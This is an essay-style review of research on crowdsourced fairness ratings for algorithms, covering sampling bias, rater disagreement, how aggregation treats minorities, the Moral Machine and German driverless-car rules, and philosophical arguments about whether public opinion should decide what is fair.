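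Choosing another opt-in source involves a trade-off. *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* compared sources using 13,053 respondents and found that those with demographic quotas matched the population more closely, even on attitudes the quotas didn't cover, but had less attentive respondents. Two simple attention checks at the start of the survey improved the answers without making the samples less representative. Adjusting the data statistically afterwards is less dependable. The polling firm Langer Research (2026) lists eight studies in which this didn't consistently make opt-in data more accurate.

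### Which raters disagree

An unrepresentative sample distorts an average only if overrepresented groups disagree with underrepresented ones. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, looked for such disagreements among 329 US workers on Prolific in December 2021. Just over half were liberals or Democrats, compared with a third of the public, although the researchers had made a special effort to recruit conservatives. The workers rated, from 1 to 7, how fair it is for a bail algorithm to use each of eight kinds of information.

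Politics was the only characteristic with a detectable link to a rater's average score. Average ratings were 0.24 points higher with each step along a five-level scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative", a difference of nearly one point from end to end. The gap was widest for juvenile misdemeanours, at about 1.6 points. But raters of all political views ranked the eight kinds of information in nearly the same order, with the current charge and adult record near the top and race and gender near the bottom.

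So politics matters, but it probably didn't distort this average by much. Giving the sample the same political mix as the public would raise the mean by roughly 0.1 points or less, because 0.24 points per step is a small effect and the sample's mix differed only moderately from the public's. The same imbalance would distort the average more on a question that divides people more sharply, such as whether an algorithm should favour marginalized applicants.

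The researchers found no detectable link between the average score and age, gender, race or education. The lack of a link is informative for gender, race and education, because the study had at least a 97% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. It had only a 65% chance of detecting a difference that size between people who worked in law and those who didn't.

The evidence on personal experience is less certain. The about 48 raters who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.82 points lower than other raters did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points lower. Their average across all eight kinds of information wasn't detectably lower. Chance could explain the two differences, since they were among 80 results, covering ten rater characteristics and eight kinds of information. People also attend bail hearings for different reasons, and a defendant's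 mother may see the matter differently from a lawyer.

Country may matter more than any of these characteristics. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States through a marketing company, with samples matched to each country's population by age and gender. Respondents chose the most suitable fairness criterion for hiring, an employee award and a school art prize. The options were demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and "quantitative parity", which means selecting the same number of people from each group regardless of group size. The French most often chose quantitative parity, while the Japanese and Americans most often chose equal opportunity. The Chinese leaned towards equalized odds, though their choice depended on the scenario. Men and women differed only slightly, and so did religious and non-religious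 people within a country.

These results include only the 38% of people surveyed who answered at least four of eight comprehension questions correctly: 512 in China, 496 in Japan, 284 in the United States and 241 in France. The original samples matched their countries on age and gender, but these smaller groups may not.

Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the French participants may have preferred quantitative parity because it is the easiest criterion to understand, or may have clicked the first option. Confusion alone doesn't explain this well, because almost as few Americans passed the test and they preferred a different criterion. Individual preferences also weren't very settled. Only 30% to 40% of people in each country chose the same criterion in all three scenarios, though random choices among four options would have produced about 6%.

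### Asking the people a system affects

Even a perfectly representative sample of American adults would include very few people waiting for a bail decision. Researchers who want to hear from the people a system affects usually have to seek them out, and most then talk to them instead of collecting ratings.

For *A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Woodruff, Fox and colleagues held five-hour workshops in 2016 with 44 adults from the San Francisco Bay Area who were Black, Hispanic or Latinx, or had low incomes and no college degree. They held follow-up interviews with 11 participants. Most participants had never heard of algorithmic unfairness, but they quickly connected it with being pulled over by police or followed around shops.

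A survey about error rates would have captured little of their main concerns. They considered small statistical gaps between groups natural and impossible to fix. They were angry about how computer systems portray people like them, as when a search engine's suggestions linked Black men and children with crime, and they worried about what their children would learn from it. If asked only to rate an algorithm with error rates of 6% and 8%, they might have given mild answers despite their anger about these portrayals.

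The workshops themselves influenced the answers. They took place at Google, and participants knew the company was involved. The researchers used the term "algorithmic discrimination" instead of "fairness", which they thought people might understand too narrowly, and the stronger term may have drawn stronger reactions. They also didn't talk to more privileged people, so the study can't show that such people judge algorithms differently from the participants.

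In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed four parents and eight social-work students, five of whom had worked in the field. Each participant spent about 90 minutes examining the predictions of a tool modelled on one that a Pennsylvania county uses to screen calls to its child-abuse hotline. Eight of the 12 said that a fair tool must satisfy equalized odds. On average across five attributes, such as race and the child's age, 43% supported demographic parity and 42% supported leaving the attribute out.

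Other papers cite this result as evidence that people prefer equalized odds in child protection, but eight people are too few to support that claim. Even if the 12 participants had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with support anywhere from about 35% to 90%. The researchers saw no difference between parents and social workers, but with four people in one group and eight in the other, they could have noticed only a very large one. The parents came from parent groups and the researchers' own social media, and nothing suggests that child-protection workers had ever investigated these parents.

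The interviews are more useful for learning people's reasons. One parent wanted the tool to ignore race because using it would open "room for systemic racism", while one student wanted the tool to use race to cancel out racial bias. Both wanted to reduce bias but disagreed about what the tool would do with the information, and evidence might settle that disagreement. A rating scale would show only their opposite answers. Participants also explained why only two of the 12 wanted the tool to ignore a child's age: a baby can't tell anyone what is happening at home. But 12 interviews are too few to show much about how common each reason is, and an interviewer who probes an answer can change it.

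Workers on a crowd platform can also discuss their judgements. In *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning*, Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2019) had 90 Mechanical Turk workers vote on whether a model that predicts reoffending should use each of 11 pieces of information. Thirty worked alone. The other 60 worked in chat groups of three, and half of the groups had a randomly chosen leader who decided when to move on. Group members voted privately, gave their reasons and, if they had disagreed, voted again.

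In some of the discussions, workers brought up facts that the survey hadn't supplied. One worker pointed out that drunk driving is a felony in some states and a misdemeanour in others, which made the rest of the group doubt whether the model should use the severity of a charge. Workers changed their minds in 48 of the 222 second votes.

Participants who changed their votes may also have been giving in. In the 74 cases where a group had split, the lone dissenter joined the other two 25 times, and the two joined the dissenter five times. Some imbalance is natural, since it is easier to change one mind than two. Groups without a leader showed no significant difference between women and men, but in groups with a leader, women changed 40% of their second votes and men 19%. This gap was only just significant, but it is a reason to record the private votes as well as the final ones.

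Workers in led groups also agreed with the study's overall majority more often than those who worked alone (86% compared with 73%). This doesn't show that discussion improved their judgement, partly because two-thirds of the workers who made up that majority were in groups.

### What a mean of 4 can hide

The raters in the bail survey gave an average of 4.06 out of 7 across the eight kinds of information, which looks like indifference. In fact they considered some kinds of information quite fair to use and others very unfair. An average over people can hide just as much. These four sets of ratings all have a mean of 4, and by the usual convention a median of 4 too:

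| Ratings | Standard deviation | Share above 4 | Share below 4 | Chance that two raters are on opposite sides of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Equal numbers give each score from 1 to 7 | 2 | 43% | 43% | 37% |
| Half give 2 and half give 6 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half give 1 and half give 7 | 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically lie from the mean, separates unanimous indifference from a complete split. It doesn't separate people spread evenly along the scale from people in two opposed camps, since both have a standard deviation of 2. The shares above and below the midpoint help separate these two cases, but a 6 and a 7 count the same. A bar chart of all seven scores shows everything in the table and takes up little more space than the mean.

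Researchers who have people rate several algorithms often report an agreement statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha. It is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same algorithm and *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the study. If everyone gives one algorithm a 6 and another a 2, alpha is 1. If half the raters give the first a 7 and the second a 1, and the other half do the reverse, alpha is about 0. Alpha is also about 0 if everyone considers both algorithms middling and rates them randomly between 3 and 5. Readers therefore also need the standard deviation to tell whether a low alpha reflects strong disagreement or hardly any.

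In data labelling, researchers often treat disagreement as error and take the majority's answer. With fairness ratings, this discards information about how divided people are. If half the public considers a rule very fair and half considers it very unfair, a company that adopts the rule will face opposition it couldn't have predicted from the mean rating of 4. Some of the disagreement is noise, since raters don't always repeat their own answers. Researchers could measure this noise by asking each person twice.

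### When a minority bears the harm

Suppose 900 of 1,000 raters have never been arrested and give a bail algorithm a 5, while the 100 who have been arrested give it a 1. The mean is 4.6. Better sampling can't fix this imbalance, because most people will never need bail. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) gives the example of anti-Roma views, which a majority holds in parts of Europe and which a model trained on averaged moral judgements could inherit.

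An average can even give a minority less influence than its share of the group. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a proposal to program self-driving cars with the public's moral views. Researchers would describe each person's views as a list of weights, such as how much a victim's age should count, then average the lists and have the car follow the result.

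Feffer and colleagues consider a population of two groups, each unanimous. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow of the same length, and the angle between the two arrows determines how often the groups disagree. At 90 degrees they disagree about half of all cases, and at 180 degrees about all of them. The averaged arrow lies between the two. The minority's share of the disputes it wins is the angle from the majority's arrow to the average, divided by the angle between the groups. For a minority of 30%, their formula gives:

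| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

When ratings are averaged, the minority loses most where the groups disagree most. A majority vote on each case would be worse for the minority, which would lose every dispute. Raters can also exaggerate their views to pull the average towards them. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always exaggerate enough to get exactly what it wants, whatever the minority reports. Raters in an anonymous survey have little reason to exaggerate, but they would have a reason if a company promised to adopt the result.

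Real groups aren't unanimous, and few fairness surveys average weights in this way, so the percentages don't apply directly. But the alternatives that Feffer and colleagues discuss are relevant to any survey. Taking the median of each weight makes exaggeration pointless, but in their model the majority then wins every dispute. Adopting the views of one person picked at random gives a 30% minority its way 30% of the time, and nobody gains by lying, but few people would accept a bail policy chosen by lottery. Feffer and colleagues also suggest combining votes with discussion. In van Berkel's groups, when anyone gave way during discussion, it was usually the dissenter.

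Reporting each group's results separately is simpler and avoids combining them, but finding enough people is difficult. When Tang and colleagues opened a survey on Prolific to Indigenous Americans only, they had 79 responses after eight days. With a standard deviation of 2, the mean of 79 ratings has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, which is small enough to detect the gap in the bail example but not a subtle one. The researcher also has to choose the groups before seeing the answers.

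She could instead give the people affected more weight in a single average. If each of the 100 people who have been arrested counts three times, the mean in the bail example falls from 4.6 to exactly 4, and if each counts five times it falls to 3.6. The ratings don't show which weight is right. It also isn't obvious who should get the extra weight, since bail decisions affect crime victims and defendants' children too. If she publishes each group's ratings alongside the weighted average, readers who disagree with her weights can at least apply their own.

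## From what people think fair to what is fair

Even if a survey passes every test so far and finds that 70% of the adult public calls a hiring rule fair, the company still needs a reason to act on that opinion. The four main possible reasons are that the crowd is probably right, that people are entitled to a say in the rules that govern them, that people trust and obey rules they consider fair, and that moral reasoning has to start from somebody's judgements.

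### Two preferences about driverless cars

The Moral Machine, a website built by Edmond Awad and colleagues, showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asked whom it should spare. Visitors from around the world preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had a weaker preference for saving people of high social status and people of a healthy weight. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, use these results to ask what public preferences should count for.

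One useful test case comes from separate research by one of the three authors, in which people always chose to save someone without a disability over someone with one, even when the disability was mild. A self-driving car that followed this preference would steer towards a wheelchair user to spare someone who can walk, which would wrong disabled people. For anyone who finds that debatable, a preference for saving one's own ethnic group can serve as the test case instead.

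The second is the preference for the young, which German rules forbid cars from acting on. acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017) announced 20 guidelines from a government commission. One prohibits any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, told Just Auto that human dignity is inviolable, so nobody may program a car to hit "the man with the walking frame" when in doubt. The guidelines aren't law, but since 2021 German road traffic law has also barred autonomous cars from weighing human lives by personal characteristics.

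### The crowd as evidence

The first argument treats raters as witnesses to what is fair:

1. Whether a rule is fair has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the survey.
2. Each rater is more likely to be right than wrong.
3. Raters make their mistakes independently of each other.
4. So the majority of a large crowd is very probably right.

The conclusion follows from the premises, as the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his theorem and its successors. If each of *n* voters is right with the same probability *p*, and *n* is odd, the chance that a majority is right is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) over every *k* above *n*/2. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, that chance is about 84%. If they are each right 45% of the time, it is about 16%, and adding more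 such voters lowers it further.

| Number of raters | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 45% of the time | Right 55% of the time on average, with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% | 63% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 74% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 75% |

In the last column, the third premise no longer holds. Three-quarters of the questions are straightforward, and each rater gets them right 60% of the time. The rest mislead everyone in the same way, perhaps through a confusing chart, and each rater gets them right only 40% of the time. Each rater still averages 55%, but the majority can't be right more than about 75% of the time, because a large crowd gets nearly all the misleading questions wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a theorem for cases like this, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

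Raters in a fairness survey never talk to each other, but they aren't fully independent, because they all read the same vignette and most grew up with similar ideas about who deserves what. Some researchers weaken independence further by paying for agreement. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation of U.S. Recidivism* (2025) offered Prolific participants bonuses intended to align their fairness judgements with common sense. A rater who wants the bonus has a reason to report what she expects others to think, and such guesses can't be counted as separate judgements.

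A standard that a society settled before the vote would satisfy the first premise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, the premise doesn't require moral facts that exist apart from human beings. It does rule out defining "fair" as "approved by most people", because the majority would then be right by definition and its vote wouldn't be evidence of anything.

The second premise is the hardest to check. If 56 of 101 raters call a hiring rule fair, the rule could be fair and the raters right 55% of the time, or it could be unfair and the raters right 45% of the time. The result is equally likely in both cases, because each rater has a 55% chance of saying "fair". So the votes can't show whether raters are right more often than wrong. High agreement can't show this either, since people who share a prejudice also agree.

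A researcher could test raters on questions with known answers, but good scores wouldn't show that they judge fairness well. Someone who gets easy moral cases right, such as whether an employer may reject people for their eye colour, may still do badly on equalized odds. Many raters did little better than guessing on the nine-question tests of fairness criteria, which is a bad sign, but even a perfect score would show only that a rater understood the rule she was judging. Education may not identify competent raters either, since the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that people without degrees might be just as competent or more so. The philosopher David Estlund argues that nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who is competent, and therefore that nobody may exclude the supposedly incompetent from government. By the same reasoning, a company can't establish that its raters do better than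 chance.

Savulescu and colleagues point out that large majorities once approved of the subordination of women and the persecution of heretics, and that it may have taken argument against common intuitions to change this. The fact that societies have improved may therefore not show that most people are good at moral judgement. Savulescu and colleagues do think that an intuition gains support when people in very different cultures share it, because local prejudice is then a less likely explanation. But the Moral Machine's worldwide preferences include saving the rich over the poor and the slim over the fat, so global agreement doesn't filter out prejudice very well.

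In the disability case, raters may share an error. Savulescu and colleagues cite evidence that most people, including doctors, misjudge what living with a disability would be like for them, and that disabled people report high life satisfaction. If raters save the non-disabled person because they all overestimate how bad a disabled life is, a million of them are no more reliable than a hundred. The preference for saving the young involves no obvious error of this kind, so those ratings may be some evidence that a child's death is the greater loss. A German legislator could accept this and still deny that the state should let cars rank people.

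### Whether a survey gives people a say

The legitimacy argument is that people who have to live under a rule are entitled to a say in it, whether or not their views are right. Hiring and bail algorithms apply rules to millions of people who never voted on them. A company that surveys such people and follows the results respects their entitlement in a way that one relying on its own engineers doesn't. Savulescu and colleagues accept part of this. They argue that in a democracy, matching public preferences is at least one reason in a policy's favour, but that a law most people dislike is still legitimate if they had a part in the process that produced it.

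The argument is weakest where it treats being asked for an opinion as having a say. A voter knows that her vote will help decide something, and she can vote against the people who made a bad rule. A crowd worker rates a fictional algorithm, chooses among options that a researcher wrote, and usually never hears what happened next. She can take part because a platform admitted her, and people it turned away have no equivalent chance. Payment isn't the problem, since courts pay jurors too.

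The Moral Machine is an awkward example for the argument. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that its original purpose was to learn how people make ethical decisions, and that they later realised they could also use the answers to automate decisions. They call the 1.3 million people who answered "voters", but few of those people can have expected their answers to be used to set policy for cars.

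A related project came closer to giving people a say. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, must choose which of several hundred organisations should receive each food donation. To build a system that would make this choice, a few dozen donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and employees compared possible recipients, many of them up to 100 times. They knew the work and were affected by the results. But the people who eat the food were represented only by the organisations that feed them.

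Unlike a survey or a set of comparisons, deliberation requires participants to give reasons and lets them object to the question. It also creates a problem for the first argument. When people pool their information, each is better informed, but their judgements become more alike, so the majority is less of a check on a shared mistake. And discussion doesn't guarantee that a minority influences the outcome, since a lone dissenter may give in.

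Savulescu and colleagues would use large surveys for breadth and citizens' juries for depth, then require policymakers to work within what the public said. This is better than a survey alone, though it leaves the final decision to a small group. Savulescu and colleagues consider that unavoidable for complicated technologies.

Even an excellent procedure wouldn't justify the car that steers towards disabled people. People are entitled to a say because each of them counts equally, and a rule that gives some of them less protection from being killed is inconsistent with that equality. In the German case, the argument supports the law over the ratings, because a parliament elected by German voters passed the law, while the ratings came from unelected visitors to a website.

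### Approval as a forecast

A practical argument for ratings is that people trust and comply with systems they consider fair, and a system does no good if people refuse to use it, so designers should build what raters approve of. This may appeal to a company that wants people to use its system, even if it doesn't care whether raters are right or entitled to a say. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a 2026 study of moral judgement in traffic, similarly suggests that building ethical settings into driverless cars may foster public trust.

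Approval doesn't always predict behaviour. In earlier work by the Moral Machine group, 76% of participants said they would prefer cars that save the most lives. But when they rated their willingness to buy a car from 1 to 100, the median was 19 for one that would sacrifice its passengers and 50 for one that would protect them. They also said they would be less likely to buy any self-driving car if the government required it to save the most lives. These are only statements about buying, but they suggest that people want to be exempt from a rule they approve of for everyone.

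Suppose a company could use ratings to forecast drivers' behaviour perfectly. Rule A would prevent 90% of road deaths among the people who use it, and 30% of drivers would accept it. Rule B would prevent 80%, and 60% would accept it. If everyone else's risk stays the same, rule A would prevent 27% of all deaths and rule B 48%, so the company has a strong moral reason to choose rule B. The lives saved justify that choice, and the ratings only help to predict how many there will be.

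If rule B became popular because it directed cars towards disabled people, the company could use the same forecast to estimate how many buyers it would attract by doing wrong. Trust can also increase the harm a bad system does. In the loan study by Kaufman and colleagues, redesigning a chart made people trust a biased model more without reducing its bias, so a lender that used such a chart would treat more customers unfairly. The argument hardly applies to bail, because defendants can't choose another court.

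German legislators might learn from the forecast that the ban on choosing by age will deter some buyers. They could respond by changing the law, subsidising the cars or explaining the rule better. Savulescu and colleagues go further and say governments could use incentives or even coercion if people won't buy the more ethical car.

### Considered judgements

In the fourth argument, ratings have a more modest role. In 1951 John Rawls described a procedure for ethics that philosophers later developed into the method of reflective equilibrium. You start with carefully considered judgements about particular cases, look for principles that would explain them, and test those principles on new cases. When a principle and a judgement conflict, you revise whichever you have less reason to keep, and you continue until they fit together. The argument is that every moral theory relies on some intuitions,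 so it is arbitrary to use only those of a few philosophers.

Peter Singer objects that our intuitions probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex and customs that once helped groups survive. If so, making them consistent would only give us a consistent set of prejudices. Savulescu and colleagues reply that an intuition can count as evidence until someone shows that it comes from bias. They add that philosophers' intuitions, like everyone else's, change with how a case is described. Excluding the public would therefore require evidence that its intuitions are worse.

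Rawls counted only the considered judgements of people who are impartial, know the relevant facts, have a sympathetic understanding of the interests at stake and try hard to overcome their own prejudices. Savulescu and colleagues admit that few survey respondents come close to this. They would instead remove answers that depend on wording or mood, and make sure that participants understand the question and have time to think.

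Few of the ratings in earlier sections would pass such a screen. Workers whom the Master algorithm had just rejected weren't impartial. Many people who approved of demographic parity had misunderstood it, and the loan ratings changed when the same data appeared as text instead of a scatterplot. The controversial kidney choices were too unstable to show a person's considered judgement. The judgements of people who spent about 95 minutes building their own fairness criteria are better candidates, but they came from only 18 people.

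A more promising example is the objection to using the criminal records of a defendant's friends and family to decide bail. Only about a quarter of Mechanical Turk raters accepted the practice, and the objection fits a principle that most moral theories share, that nobody should suffer for what somebody else did. Albach found that raters mostly care whether information makes decisions more accurate, so a researcher using reflective equilibrium should test the objection on a harder case by asking whether raters would still object if a friend's record predicted reoffending very well. If they wouldn't, their objection wasn't based on the principle about other people's actions.

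Savulescu and colleagues apply their own screen to the Moral Machine's results and accept most of them, which seems too generous. Participants chose to take part and were disproportionately men in their twenties and thirties. Savulescu and colleagues are reassured because age, gender, income and politics hardly affected preferences among the some 490,000 people who answered questions about themselves. But the older women in that group had also chosen to visit a website about car crashes, so they may not resemble other older women.

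After the screen, policymakers compare the remaining preferences with the main moral theories and dismiss any that conflict with most reasonable theories. The preference against disabled people should fail this test, but less easily than one would hope, because utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, often give priority to people without disabilities, as do some standard measures in health economics. Whether utilitarianism supports this priority depends on how much disability reduces well-being, and the evidence on life satisfaction suggests that people overestimate the reduction. The method can therefore expose the error if someone checks the facts and doesn't just count theories.

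Ethical theories disagree about whether age should matter. Utilitarians would usually save the younger person, who has more life ahead, while the German commission, which takes a Kantian view of dignity, rejects the comparison. Savulescu and colleagues say they have no ready method for handling a popular preference that some theories support and others reject. In the meantime, German carmakers must obey the law, and anyone who thinks it is mistaken can use the ratings as one argument for changing it.

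### Building ratings into a system

Some researchers have gone beyond measuring opinion and built systems that act on it. Noothigattu and colleagues took 18,254,285 choices between pairs of outcomes from the Moral Machine, learned a model of each voter, combined the models into one, and used the combined model to decide new cases.

Their system describes each possible crash outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many elderly women or male executives would die and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Each voter has a list of weights, β, one for each number. An outcome's score, β·*x*, is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The model assumes that a voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* with probability Φ(β·(*x* − *z*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores are equal, this probability is 50%, and if *x* scores one point higher, it is 84%. The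 system averages all voters' weights and picks the outcome that scores highest using those averages.

This method assumes that people's moral views are weighted sums, that about 14 answers are enough to find the weights, and that careless or uninformed answers mostly cancel out. In simulations, even with 30 choices per voter, it picked the true winner among five options only 84.3% of the time. The averaged model made the same choice as the larger set of individual models in 98.2% of comparisons between two options, but this measures only how well averaging reproduces the vote, and no test could have shown that the car chose rightly.

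The researchers raise some of these doubts themselves, and ask whether gender and profession should affect who lives. Their system also uses the vote only when neither a technical way of avoiding the dilemma nor a legal constraint settles the decision. In Germany, the law would apply first and would require the model to ignore whether someone is an executive or an elderly woman, which would remove most of the preferences the voters had expressed.

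Critics object to the data as well as the method. The philosopher John Harris, whom Savulescu and colleagues quote, called it "outrageous in the extreme" to let such preferences decide who dies. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* points out that the dilemmas assume a car that identifies everyone and foresees every death with complete certainty. Feffer and colleagues showed that averaging the weights gives a minority less influence than its size warrants. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tried other voting rules on the same data, with one model per country, and warned that its results don't show such models can automate moral reasoning.

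Rachel Freedman and colleagues gave the crowd a smaller role in a system for kidney exchange. The system first finds the ways of matching donors with patients that allow the most transplants, and uses weights learned from 289 Mechanical Turk workers only to break ties. This is easier to defend because a separate principle has already narrowed the options. But Noothigattu and colleagues spotted a problem even here. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that saving the young one is worth nine times as much, just as most people would choose $11 over $10 even though it is worth only slightly more.

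Delphi, an AI model trained to make moral judgements, relies far more on the crowd. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it learned from 1.75 million human judgements, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Using it elsewhere assumes that these workers' judgements represent everyone's.

In *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024) tried to learn which fairness criteria the public cares about. They recruited 85 people through Prolific and kept 75. Each rated a tool that predicts whether a donated kidney will be accepted for a given patient, using ten donors with ten potential recipients each. The researchers assumed that each rating was a weighted mix of six criteria plus noise, and fitted the weights to the ratings. Equal accuracy received between 38% and 48% of the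 weight and equal opportunity less than 1%. The tool did badly on equal opportunity for age and gender, but because the public seemed not to care about that criterion, the researchers concluded that participants saw the tool as reasonably fair.

The ratings can't support that conclusion. Equal opportunity here compares groups among patients who received a transplant, and only one of the ten patients in the paper's printed example had received one. One patient isn't enough to compare two groups, so raters may have ignored the criterion because they couldn't tell whether it was met. The weights must also add up to 100%, so someone who judged the tool by something else, such as whether it favoured patients who lived nearby, would still appear to hold some mix of the six criteria.

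Another flaw in the formula is that it lets unfairness cancel out. The paper defines the sixth criterion as 100% minus the equal-opportunity share, so a gap of −0.5 between old and young on one criterion is a gap of +0.5 on the other. According to the model, a rater who cared equally about these two criteria and nothing else would consider the tool perfectly fair.

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) rely on people's reactions to particular cases instead of assuming a fairness criterion. They showed 43 undergraduates 50 pairs of real defendants from Florida and asked whether the two in each pair should be treated equally. A program then looked for the most accurate model of reoffending whose predictions differed by no more than a chosen limit, γ, for any two defendants a student said should be treated equally. If γ is 0.1, two such defendants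 can't have predicted risks of 50% and 80%.

The students disagreed widely, and the model's error rate depended on whose judgments constrained it. Without constraints the model was wrong 32% of the time, and the strictest constraints could raise that to 50%, no better than chance. Even among students who had matched about 16 pairs, the error rates varied by nearly eight percentage points. Jung and colleagues warn against using the results to change policy, because the students weren't affected by the algorithm. Defendants might have given very different answers.

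Another limit, which better raters wouldn't remove, is that the constraints only compare people. A court that denied bail to everybody would satisfy every constraint. Jung and colleagues accept this because they distinguish fairness from justice. They retell a story in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser reportedly said that the police had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, since they were hitting everyone else too. The system relies on accuracy to rule out absurd results, so the students' judgements were never meant to decide alone what the court should do.

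*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) extends the idea to communities with different standards. If one community lets two similar people's scores differ by 0.4 and another allows only 0.1, a system moving from the first to the second would have to change scores of 0 and 0.4, for example to 0.15 and 0.25. Shah works out the smallest such change for larger groups, but any guarantee holds only relative to the panel that supplied the judgements. If each panel had compared only people within its own community, a system could satisfy both by giving everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in the other a score of 1. Preventing that requires comparisons between the communities, and Shah describes choosing how to combine their rules as a further normative decision.
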